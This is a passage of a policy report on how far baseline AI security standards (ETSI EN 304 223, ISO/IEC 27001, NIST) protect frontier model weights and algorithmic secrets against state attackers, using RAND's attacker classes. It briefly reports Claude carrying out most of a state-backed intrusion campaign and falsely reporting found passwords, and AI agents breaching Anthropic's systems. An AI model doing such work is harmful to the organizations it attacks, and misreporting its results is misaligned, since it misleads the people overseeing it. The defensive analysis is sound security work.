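# Baseline AI security standards and state-level threats to frontier models

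## Frontier models, the secrets behind them and the documents meant to protect them

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence when it is built. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near that level, and they are usually called frontier developers. Like any technology company, they have secrets to protect, such as customer records and payroll data. They also have finished models and unpublished methods for building better ones, and foreign intelligence services have reason to want both.

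In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) warned that cyber intrusions and insiders could give Chinese companies access to American models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and AI hardware technology. Toner also cautioned that Chinese AI scientists are innovative themselves, and that a policy attributing all their progress to theft would be mistaken.

There is plenty of advice on protecting AI systems, and most of it is meant for everyone who builds or runs them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a recent European example, covers any type of business in any sector. It applies equally to a retailer adapting a chatbot and a company training the world's most capable model.

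### Model weights

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, in a mathematical function until its outputs are good. The developer stores the weights in files, which run to terabytes for a frontier model, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organization RAND (2024). Those files hold the result of all the developer's spending on chips, data and research.

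RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The most expensive single run now costs roughly ten times what GPT-4's did, according to Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which draws on the database of the research group Epoch AI. Final training runs are the smaller part of development spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Spending has since risen steeply. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that presumably includes the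 cost of serving customers.

Someone who copies the files pays none of this. According to RAND, the thief needs two more things to use a stolen model. The first is computing power for inference, which means running the finished model to get answers and takes far less computing than training. The second is the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that fall comes from better models rather than cheaper computing, so a thief with an old file would not benefit from all of it. The running cost was never much of an obstacle for a government, though.

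Developers also cannot supervise a stolen copy of a model. They normally keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a channel for customers' requests, so they can refuse a request, watch for misuse and close an account. A thief can run the copy on other servers without these controls, train it further and remove its refusals. Nobody can recall the files. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

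A stolen model loses value over time. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, models this process. On this view, a thief gains only a temporary lead. The importance of that lead depends on what the model can do. A year's early use of a model that excels at breaking into computer systems could matter a great deal. If a developer publishes a model's weights, as makers of open-weight models do, guarding its own copies against theft becomes pointless.

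### Algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets, which RAND calls algorithmic insights, are unpublished methods and know-how for building better models. The term, as used in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training run, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. It excludes the weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

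One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that stole the idea before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained from then on much more useful. The RAND team writes that stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen method gives a "generative advantage" that carries over from one model to the next. Exploiting that advantage takes chips, data and engineers, but a thief without them could still sell the method to someone better equipped.

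Denain and Wu's figures suggest why such methods are worth stealing. If about nine-tenths of a developer's research computing goes to finding out what works, a competitor who already knows can skip much of the search. However, there is little evidence that companies behind the frontier save money this way. If they did, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing than at OpenAI. Denain and Wu found a larger share at one Chinese developer, MiniMax (about 23 percent), but the share at another, Z.ai, was about 12 percent, close to OpenAI's.

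For defenders, the bigger difference between model weights and training methods is in their size and where they are kept. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, since most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the whole file, and a monitoring team has a chance of noticing terabytes leaving the network. A training method may exist in code, an internal memo, slides for executives and the memories of the people who worked on it, all at the same time. Some of the most valuable methods are also very short. Participants in the RAND team's workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism, which underlies the transformer design of modern language models, could leak through a casual conversation at a party. The two kinds of asset overlap a little, since a thief who studies stolen weights can learn something about the methods behind them.

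### Theft, sabotage and the attacker's tools

OpenSSF's glossary entry *CIA Triad* (2024) gives the definitions of information security's three classic aims from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality means only authorized people can see the information. Integrity means nobody can improperly change or destroy it. Availability means those who need it can access it reliably and on time.

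Theft breaches confidentiality but leaves the owner's copy unchanged, which is one reason a victim may take a long time to notice. Sabotage attacks integrity or availability. An attacker might plant malicious material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves (data poisoning), tamper with the weights, or shut down a data center during a training run. Sabotage also requires different defenses, since strict limits on who can copy the weights do nothing about poisoned text that the developer collected from the public web. Both RAND reports concentrate on theft and mention integrity and availability only briefly, so their levels of protection do not address much of the sabotage problem.

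A control is a specific security measure, such as a locked server room or a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), last extended in August 2025, is a long catalog of controls. NIST defines exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", and OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) repeats that definition. A thief who breaks in to steal a model's weights still has to get a very large file out.

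A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that neither the maker nor the wider security community has yet found or fixed, so the maker has had zero days to deal with it. Installing updates promptly, the staple of ordinary security advice, does not help against one because no update exists.

An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or a contractor. An intelligence service can bribe insiders, blackmail them, or get its own candidate hired. The 32 experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, though they disagreed about much else, especially what the most capable states can do.

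The US Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection, so that data moves between them only by hand and under human control. A developer could air-gap some of its research machines, but not a model that has to answer customers online, so the most commercially useful copies of the weights are among the hardest to isolate.

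### Standards, guidance, contracts and rules

Companies learn which controls they should have from several kinds of document. These documents differ in authority, but the differences are easy to miss because the wording is often much the same.

A voluntary standard is written by a committee, typically of companies, public bodies and technical experts, that settles the text by consensus or vote. ETSI's committee on securing AI wrote EN 304 223. The word "shall" appears on nearly every page, but the requirements bind only companies that want to claim conformity. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, but that deadline put no duty on AI developers. Ignoring a voluntary standard breaks no law, though a developer that does so may lose customers who insist on conformity.

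Agency guidance is advice that a government body, such as a cybersecurity or intelligence agency, issues without needing approval from a committee of companies. The agency may know about attacks that have not been made public. Ignoring the guidance carries no direct penalty, but a company that does so might find the decision hard to justify after a breach.

A customer can set security requirements through a contract clause. A defense ministry, for example, can require particular controls from its suppliers, and can withhold payment or end the contract if a supplier fails to maintain them. The clause binds only companies that sign, and a developer that finds the terms too burdensome can turn down the business if it can afford to.

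A legal rule comes from a legislature, or from a regulator the legislature has empowered. It applies to companies whether or not they agree, and those that ignore it risk fines, court orders or the loss of a license.

The same list of controls can be mandatory for some organizations and voluntary for others. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* explains that US federal policy and law require a minimum set of controls from NIST's catalog for federal information systems. These include systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. Agencies can also write the catalog into agreements with outside parties as the minimum for adequate security. For a private company running its own systems for its own customers, the same controls are voluntary. Whether a document is binding is therefore separate from how strict its controls are.

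### What "baseline" means

A baseline is a minimum set of controls for a wide range of organizations. NIST describes its baselines as a "starting point", from which each organization adds, removes or adjusts controls to fit its circumstances. It has three security baselines, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. A frontier developer using them would presumably choose the high one.

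NIST lists several conditions that its baselines, even the high one, do not address. They include insider threats and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded intruders, often working for states, who can stay inside a network for months or years. NIST advises that an organization facing either will likely need further controls from the catalog. Insiders and long-term intrusions are two of the main ways an intelligence service would go after model weights.

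It is reasonable for a baseline to leave out protection against foreign spies. NIST points out that small businesses and municipalities may lack the staff and money even for the controls it does include, and few of them would adopt a minimum that also required defenses against foreign spies. But it is a mistake to assume that a company that has met the minimum is safe from every attacker. EN 304 223 leaves room for that mistake because its only provision that names model weights requires "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential, and the developer has to judge what is proportionate.

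RAND instead started with the attackers. It sorted their operations into five classes, from those of a lone amateur to the top-priority efforts of a leading state, and described a level of protection to match each. A frontier developer may have to plan for the most capable classes, but most of the documents available to it were written for a much wider range of organizations that face lesser threats. This raises the question of how much those documents can help a company that an intelligence service has made a priority target.

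## What state attackers can do, and what is known of attempts on AI developers

RAND's five classes describe individual operations rather than the organizations that run them. The same intelligence service can run both careless, inexpensive operations and patient, expensive ones, so a developer learns less from knowing who the attacker is than from knowing how much effort is behind the attack. Each class sets rough upper limits on the people, time and money behind one operation, and on what the attackers have before they start. The definitions date from 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced them unchanged in 2026.

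| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider already has access |
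| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 experienced people from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, and the resources of a state |

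Infrastructure here means the servers, tools and accounts attackers work from. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it. RAND developed the classes with experts and calls them thresholds along a continuum, so the difference between budgets of $9 million and $11 million means very little. Operations in OC4 and OC5 are state-level.

### What a state has that a criminal gang lacks

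The budget ceiling for OC4 is $10 million, ten times that of OC3. A successful criminal gang could probably raise that much, but would have much more trouble getting a government's backing. An OC4 operation has legal cover, so its members have little to fear from their own police, and it can intercept communications infrastructure. Its hundred people also have a wider range of skills, including hacking, recruiting human sources and carrying out physical operations. If the network is well defended, the team can target the staff or plant a device in the building instead.

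Attackers can also reach AI developers through their suppliers. Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that attackers of almost any class could tamper with the open-source software that developers build on. They thought tampering with hardware would be much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence.

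For its 2024 report, RAND asked experts to score 38 ways of stealing weights. For each method, they estimated how likely a single operation in each class, from OC1 to OC5, was to succeed against an average technology company. Only eight methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A state presumably gets much of its advantage from using the same methods as criminals with more people and patience, and from combining them.

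States also pay less per attack than the prices of hacking tools suggest because, as RAND points out, they develop these tools in advance and use them many times. Even if a flaw in a popular browser costs $500,000 to find or buy, using it in one more attack adds little to the cost.

According to the definition of OC4, the top cyber-capable nations can run such operations more than 100 times a year. Neither RAND report derives this number, but other figures make it plausible. A hundred operations at the full $10 million each would cost $1 billion, and the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. North Korea's alleged spending of $400 million to $800 million would pay for 40 to 80 such operations. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post report that RAND cites, though many may have been much smaller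 than OC4 operations.

There are only a few frontier developers. A state with a hundred OC4 operations to spend could go after each of them several times a year without making any of them a top priority. Repetition helps the attacker, too. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, and the attempts were independent, twenty of them would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. (Real attempts are not independent, since a developer that catches one can learn from it.)

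OC5 operations are much rarer, limited to a handful that the most capable states prioritize above all others. RAND's experts disagreed about what these states can do. They differed especially over whether attackers have a large supply of zero-days and over side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as a device's electromagnetic emissions. Outsiders can do little to settle these disagreements, because the best evidence is secret.

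### The public record of thefts and intrusions

None of the best-known public cases shows a government stealing a frontier developer's weights, but weights have leaked. The two leaks RAND referred to in 2024 were of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers when someone posted it online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the weights apparently got out through people with permission to use them, and there is no public evidence that a state was involved.

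Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the clearest proven theft of AI secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded another company in China. Prosecutors said the material described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). No public account of the case mentions model weights.

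In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a talent program sponsored by Shanghai's municipal government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, found the evidence of a government connection insufficient and threw out the espionage convictions, but let the trade secret convictions stand. The evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in words quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding was able to keep copying Google's files for most of a year.

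In October, the US government sanctioned Ding's company and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm. The law it used covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant trade-secret theft, so the sanctions do not establish that the Chinese state was behind this theft. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

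In early 2023, a hacker took details of OpenAI's designs from an internal forum where employees discussed their work, the New York Times reported the following year. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. The public therefore has little more than the company's own judgment on whether a state was involved. An employee forum is also a natural place to look for algorithmic secrets, so the intrusion may have exposed some even though the weights were safe.

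The next OpenAI case is still before the courts. On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Executives often discussed confidential research and strategy in that room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI found the device on September 30, about two days after it was installed. The company then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed Alfozan checking behind the television.

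OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

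Prosecutors and the defense disagree about what Alfozan's Saudi connections mean. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting the engineer for a job on an AI initiative, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays WIRED. They also say that the Saudi government paid for flights home for Alfozan's wife and son, and that a Saudi military officer rebooked the flights after a cancellation. The defense replied that the officer is a relative by marriage. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover the entire bail. All this would fit espionage, but also a government that wanted to hire an engineer and then helped a citizen in trouble.

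Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail but granted release on a $1 million bond in November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors said the defense was wrong to treat the investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). So far they have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

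Security researchers, with no state involvement, carried out another intrusion that became public in October 2026. The start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to the trade publication eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its program for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

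The lack of a proven state theft is weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that discovered such a theft might also have reasons to keep it secret. The cases that become public are probably those where the attackers were clumsy or wanted publicity.

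### Copying through ordinary access

A competitor can also learn from a model without breaking into any systems. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation as one of the techniques behind the strong results of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Distillation is disputed when a developer uses someone else's model without permission.

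RAND lists unauthorized distillation among the attacks on model weights, although the copier never gets the weights. Instead, the copier trains an imitation on answers collected from the original model, and has to pay for both the answers and the training. The imitation may be much worse than the original on tasks that those answers did not cover. Securing the weight files does not prevent distillation. The developer has to recognize the copier among its customers, and the copier may be spreading its questions over many accounts.

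In April 2026 the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation copies what a model can do without stealing its weights. Even if the accusation is right, the Chinese government may not have directed the copying, since companies have commercial reasons to do it themselves. Distillation takes money, chips and machine-learning skill but none of the special powers of a state, so the attacker classes do not help much in analysing it.

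### An employee who works for a state

RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal gangs. The two groups have little in common, but robust protection against either requires a similar investment. An employee acting alone knows where the valuable files are and may already have permission to open some of them, but usually has no special equipment or training in avoiding detection.

A foreign intelligence service can supply both. It can also offer the employee money and a safe place to flee to, threaten their relatives, or combine their access with a break-in from outside. OC4 teams include specialists in human intelligence, and each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, so an employee working for a state belongs in at least OC4.

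An engineer copying documents for a ministry could look the same in a developer's logs as one copying them for a private start-up, so the developer may not be able to tell them apart. The third of RAND's five security levels is meant to stop lone insiders. A developer that stops there has prepared for the easier threat, and it might not recognize an insider working for a state, who is harder to stop. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human intelligence the highest-priority threat to algorithmic secrets.

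### A small group with capable AI agents

The attacker classes are based on an operation's number of experts, duration and budget. AI agents can replace some of the experts and shorten the operation, so a small group may be able to do more than its size and budget suggest. Cathedral, by its own account, got into a leading AI company's business systems in less than a day. That duration would put the operation in OC1.

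The definitions allow for this, because they class an operation by whether it is roughly "comparable to" the work of a stated number of people. Three people whose agents did the work of a hundred specialists would count as far more than three. But their agents could not give them a telephone network to tap, a cooperative hardware manufacturer or legal protection if they were caught. AI can therefore bring the digital part of an OC4 operation within reach of smaller groups, while much of the rest still requires a state.

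Falling prices could speed this up. Roodman's estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year implies that AI work costing $10 million today would, a year from now, cost less than $800,000. That would move it from an OC4 budget to an OC3 budget. The calculation only applies to work that AI can already do, and part of an operation's budget goes to people, travel and equipment, which are not getting cheaper nearly as fast.

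AI can also reduce the work that state attackers must do themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few key decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. But if one team can attack thirty targets, the estimate of 100 OC4 operations a year may already be too low.

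AI may also help insiders. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used a family member's chatbot account to research how to build an audio recorder, according to The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI said in a statement that it had used its own models to understand the device and identify the employee who planted it, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A company's internal AI tools can also become a weakness. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show employees material they aren't authorized to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say security staff at frontier developers have noticed this risk.

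It is hard to say how much AI has increased what each class of attacker can do. Cathedral reached business systems, which are normally easier to enter than the servers that hold a frontier model's weights, and defenders can also use agents to find and fix flaws. Still, RAND's feasibility scores described what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. For purely digital attacks, the scores for OC2 and OC3 are probably too low now. A developer that thinks no government is interested in its models could still face intrusions sophisticated enough that, a few years ago, they would have suggested a government was responsible.

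## What the consensus standards ask for

Only six of the 16 pages in EN 304 223 contain requirements. ETSI grouped these requirements under 13 principles, which cover five phases of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle has numbered provisions, 72 in all, most of them a sentence or two long. The fifth principle, "Identify, track and protect the assets", has seven, for example.

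In the provisions, "shall" marks a requirement that an organization must meet before it can claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation that it can set aside for a good reason. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should". The logging provisions, for example, require operators to log what a system and its users do, but only recommend analyzing the logs for signs of a breach. A company could therefore conform even if its logs recorded an intrusion and nobody read them.

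ETSI published nearly the same text in April 2025 as a technical specification, a type of document that a committee can approve on its own. ETSI (2025) said the aim was to raise the security of all AI systems. The three-month procedure to turn the specification into a European Standard ended on December 8, 2025. National standards bodies approved the text by vote, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. Slovenia had published the ETSI text as a national standard by early January 2026.

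The ETSI standard builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard's definition of an end user still refers to "the voluntary Code", apparently a leftover from the British text.

### The provisions that bear on theft

Provision 5.2.1-4.2, the only one that mentions weights, requires developers to "put proportionate protections in place" for any weights or training data that might be confidential. It is a "shall" provision, so a developer can't skip it, but ETSI does not state what the protections should be proportionate to, which could be the cost of training the model, the harm a thief could do with it, or the developer's budget. A developer that encrypts its weight files and one that keeps them in a guarded, isolated facility could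 both claim to conform.

Other provisions apply to "assets" or "models" in general, which includes weights. Developers shall keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. This basic step is useful because researchers copy models for experiments, and a security team can't guard copies it doesn't know about. Developers also need tools to track, authenticate and secure their assets. When they retire a model, they shall securely delete "applicable data and configuration details", which leaves some doubt about whether old weights count as data.

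The main provision on access control requires developers and operators to evaluate their access control frameworks and "identify appropriate measures" to secure APIs, models, data and training pipelines. Read literally, it does not require them to apply these measures, though an assessor would presumably expect them to.

A more concrete provision requires dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate and give each person only the permissions they need. Its stated purpose is to stop private training data from spreading to other systems. The separation also protects a model during development, but the provision does not cover the servers that a finished model has to move to before customers can use it.

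The standard requires developers that offer an API to outsiders to defend against attacks through it. Its example is a limit on how fast anyone can query the model, which makes the model harder to reverse engineer. This is the closest the standard comes to a defense against distillation, though copiers can get around the limit by using many accounts.

To secure the supply chain, developers and operators shall follow secure software processes, assess the risks of outside components and investigate outside providers. An operator can still use a poorly documented or poorly secured component if it records its reasons (such as having no other supplier), assesses the risk and adds controls to reduce it.

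Threat modeling means working out in advance who or what might attack a system, and how. Developers and operators shall analyze the threats to their systems, and the analysis should address attacks specific to AI. ETSI names three of these:

- data poisoning
- model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's answers
- membership inference, in which an attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data

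Poisoning is a form of sabotage, while inversion and membership inference mostly threaten the privacy of people whose data went into training. The provision's list does not include copying the weight files. The listed attacks are only examples, and any competent frontier developer would add theft, but one that forgot to would still have covered every attack on the list.

After the analysis, operators choose their controls based on "a range of considerations", including cost and their corporate risk tolerance. This makes sense for most companies. A shop that loses its chatbot's settings, for example, bears most of the loss itself. But if a government steals a model that excels at breaking into computer systems, much of the harm falls on the people that government later attacks, whom the company need not consider when setting its risk tolerance.

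### What the standard leaves out

ETSI's provisions don't describe the attacker. They don't mention criminals, insiders or foreign states, and they contain nothing like RAND's five classes of attacker. ETSI requires security training for staff but not background checks, and its provisions don't cover guards, locked rooms or electromagnetic emissions.

No provision limits how much data can leave the network, which is a notable gap because model weights are among the few secrets large enough for such a limit to help protect them. The provisions also don't require a second person to approve copying a sensitive file, or protection against tampering with chips and servers.

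The committee may have left out measures such as background checks and door locks because general security standards usually cover them. EN 304 223 treats AI security as part of cybersecurity, and several of its provisions rely on an organization already having ordinary protections. However, it does not require conformity with any general security standard. It has no normative references, which are other documents that an organization must also follow, and it lists the general security standard ISO/IEC 27001 only among works that may be useful.

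Some of the missing measures appear in related documents. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) gives examples of how to meet each provision. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) is written for designers of the hardware and software that AI runs on. The table shows the closest match for each missing measure.

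| Missing from EN 304 223 | Closest match in a related document |
|---|---|
| A named type of attacker | The guide lists model theft as a threat and mentions insiders in passing |
| Vetting of staff | ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on screening |
| Physical security | ISO/IEC 27001 has 14 physical controls |
| Limits on outbound data | The guide suggests alerts for large downloads; ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on data leakage |
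| Approval by two people | The guide suggests "appropriate approvals" for access to critical assets; ISO/IEC 27001 separates conflicting duties |
| Protection against hardware tampering | The platform specification requires checks at startup and disabled ports |

### How much the companion documents add

The guide works through the provisions for four kinds of organization: one that builds chatbots, such as a retailer, hospital or local council; a software company that detects fraud; a technology company that sells access to its own large language model; and a small organization that releases a model openly. The company selling access to its own model is the closest to a frontier developer.

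For the provision about weights, the guide only refers the reader back to its advice on sensitive data, which is to encrypt files in storage and in transit, restrict access by role, require more than a password to log in, and set up automatic alerts for unusual access. On access rules and alerts, it gives the language model company essentially the same advice as the fraud detection company. Elsewhere, ETSI suggests that the language model company keep its weights in protected, isolated storage, a suggestion taken from joint guidance by government cyber agencies.

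Some of the examples are a poor fit for a frontier developer. The alert for large downloads, which could catch someone stealing weights, appears under the small organization that plans to publish its model anyway. In the advice on ranking risks, the only risk described for the language model company is copyright violation. The fraud detection company adopts an undocumented model from a public website because it raises fewer false alarms, and the guide presents this as an acceptable use of the exception for poorly documented components.

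The guide is more helpful on what counts as sensitive. It warns about unauthorized access to training algorithms and hyperparameters, the settings that control how training runs. These would include some algorithmic secrets, which EN 304 223 does not mention.

An annex also gives a possible reason for not naming attackers, which is that assessments of an attacker's motivation are often inaccurate before the attack. That is a fair objection to guessing which government might want a model and why, but it applies less to RAND's classes, which describe what an operation can do. A developer can prepare for an attack by a hundred skilled people who have a year and $10 million without knowing who would send them.

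The guide's advice is optional, and an organization can meet the provisions in other ways. The guide does not cover how to verify that an organization has met them. That is covered by a separate document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. An assessment can only test an organization against existing provisions, so it could not add a requirement for background checks. But it could usefully settle what evidence a developer needs to show that its protections are proportionate.

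The platform specification, published in May 2026, is far more concrete. ETSI requires platform designers to disable external physical interfaces, such as the JTAG port, after manufacture. Engineers use this port to test and debug chips, but an intruder with physical access could use it to get inside one. The platform also needs a secure boot mechanism, which checks at startup that nobody has altered the software. Nobody may log in remotely to an account with root privilege, which gives full control of the machine.

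Several of its measures make stolen files less useful. Platforms shall keep models confidential in storage and in transit, and should support hardware-bound decryption, which allows only a machine with a designated AI chip to decrypt the model. The weights still have to be readable while the model is running, so platforms shall process them in an isolated environment. An annex describes a design in which even the platform's administrators can't enter that environment, but the annex is informative, so platforms can conform without following it.

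A frontier developer could write these requirements into its contracts with chip and server suppliers. But it can conform to EN 304 223 without doing so, because the standard came out before the platform specification and does not refer to it. The platform specification includes a table that matches provisions of EN 304 223 to features of the platform, but the table has no entry for the provision on weights.

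### Models used only inside the company

EN 304 223 has no general exemption for a frontier developer's models that no customer can use, such as new ones awaiting release and experimental versions it will never sell. A company that creates a model and deploys it internally counts as both a developer and a system operator, and the employees who use it count as end users.

So an internal coding assistant falls under most of the standard. One particularly useful provision requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. This would reduce the risk of an assistant showing employees code they are not authorized to see, a danger that security staff described to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

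It is harder to tell which requirements apply to a trained model that nobody uses yet. The requirements to keep an inventory and protect confidential weights apply whether or not the model is released. The requirement to log user actions falls on system operators, and it is unclear whether a company becomes one before it deploys the model. The company must keep an audit trail of the model's life cycle, but that could be a record of versions and changes rather than of everyone who opened the file.

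Security testing is compulsory only for models "released to System Operators and/or End-users", wording that ETSI tightened between the April specification and the December standard. Under the scope clause, the document is also not meant for academics who build systems purely for research and will not deploy them. A company might argue that its unreleased experiments deserve the same treatment. That would leave a serious gap in protection against theft, because an unreleased model may be a developer's most capable one.

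### ISO and NIST documents

ISO/IEC 27001, last revised in 2022, is the best-known general standard for managing information security. An organization assesses its own risks, chooses controls to address them, and compares its choices with an annex of 93 controls. It must justify any it leaves out. Outside auditors can then certify the organization's security management system, which gives customers some assurance that the system exists and that people follow it.

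The annex covers much of what EN 304 223 omits, including staff screening, secure areas and data leakage. ISO/IEC 27002, which explains how to implement the controls, also mentions leaks through electromagnetic emissions. But the organization decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept, so a frontier developer could hold a valid certificate after planning only for ordinary criminals.

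ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft at the end of 2025, is meant to address threats specific to AI. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so an auditor could not certify a company against it.

NIST is working from its much more detailed catalog of controls. In August 2025 it published a concept paper proposing overlays for several uses of AI, including one for AI developers. An overlay is a set of additions and changes to an existing catalog, made for a particular use. The paper did not yet specify the overlays' controls.

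The developers' overlay could matter a good deal, because the catalog already contains nearly everything missing from EN 304 223. It has controls for personnel screening, two-person approval, preventing exfiltration, electromagnetic emissions and hardware tampering. NIST leaves some of these, including two-person approval and protection against emissions, out of even its high baseline. The overlay could make them the normal choice for a company that holds valuable weights, or it could omit them too.

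NIST released a preliminary draft of its broader Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The profile applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. Each outcome is a result, such as having control over who can access an asset, and the organization chooses how to achieve it. The profile may help a developer organize its security program, but it doesn't specify how many people must approve a copy of the weights.

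At the start of 2026, ISO/IEC 27001 was the only one of these four in final form, and it is not specific to AI.

### Why the wording is so general

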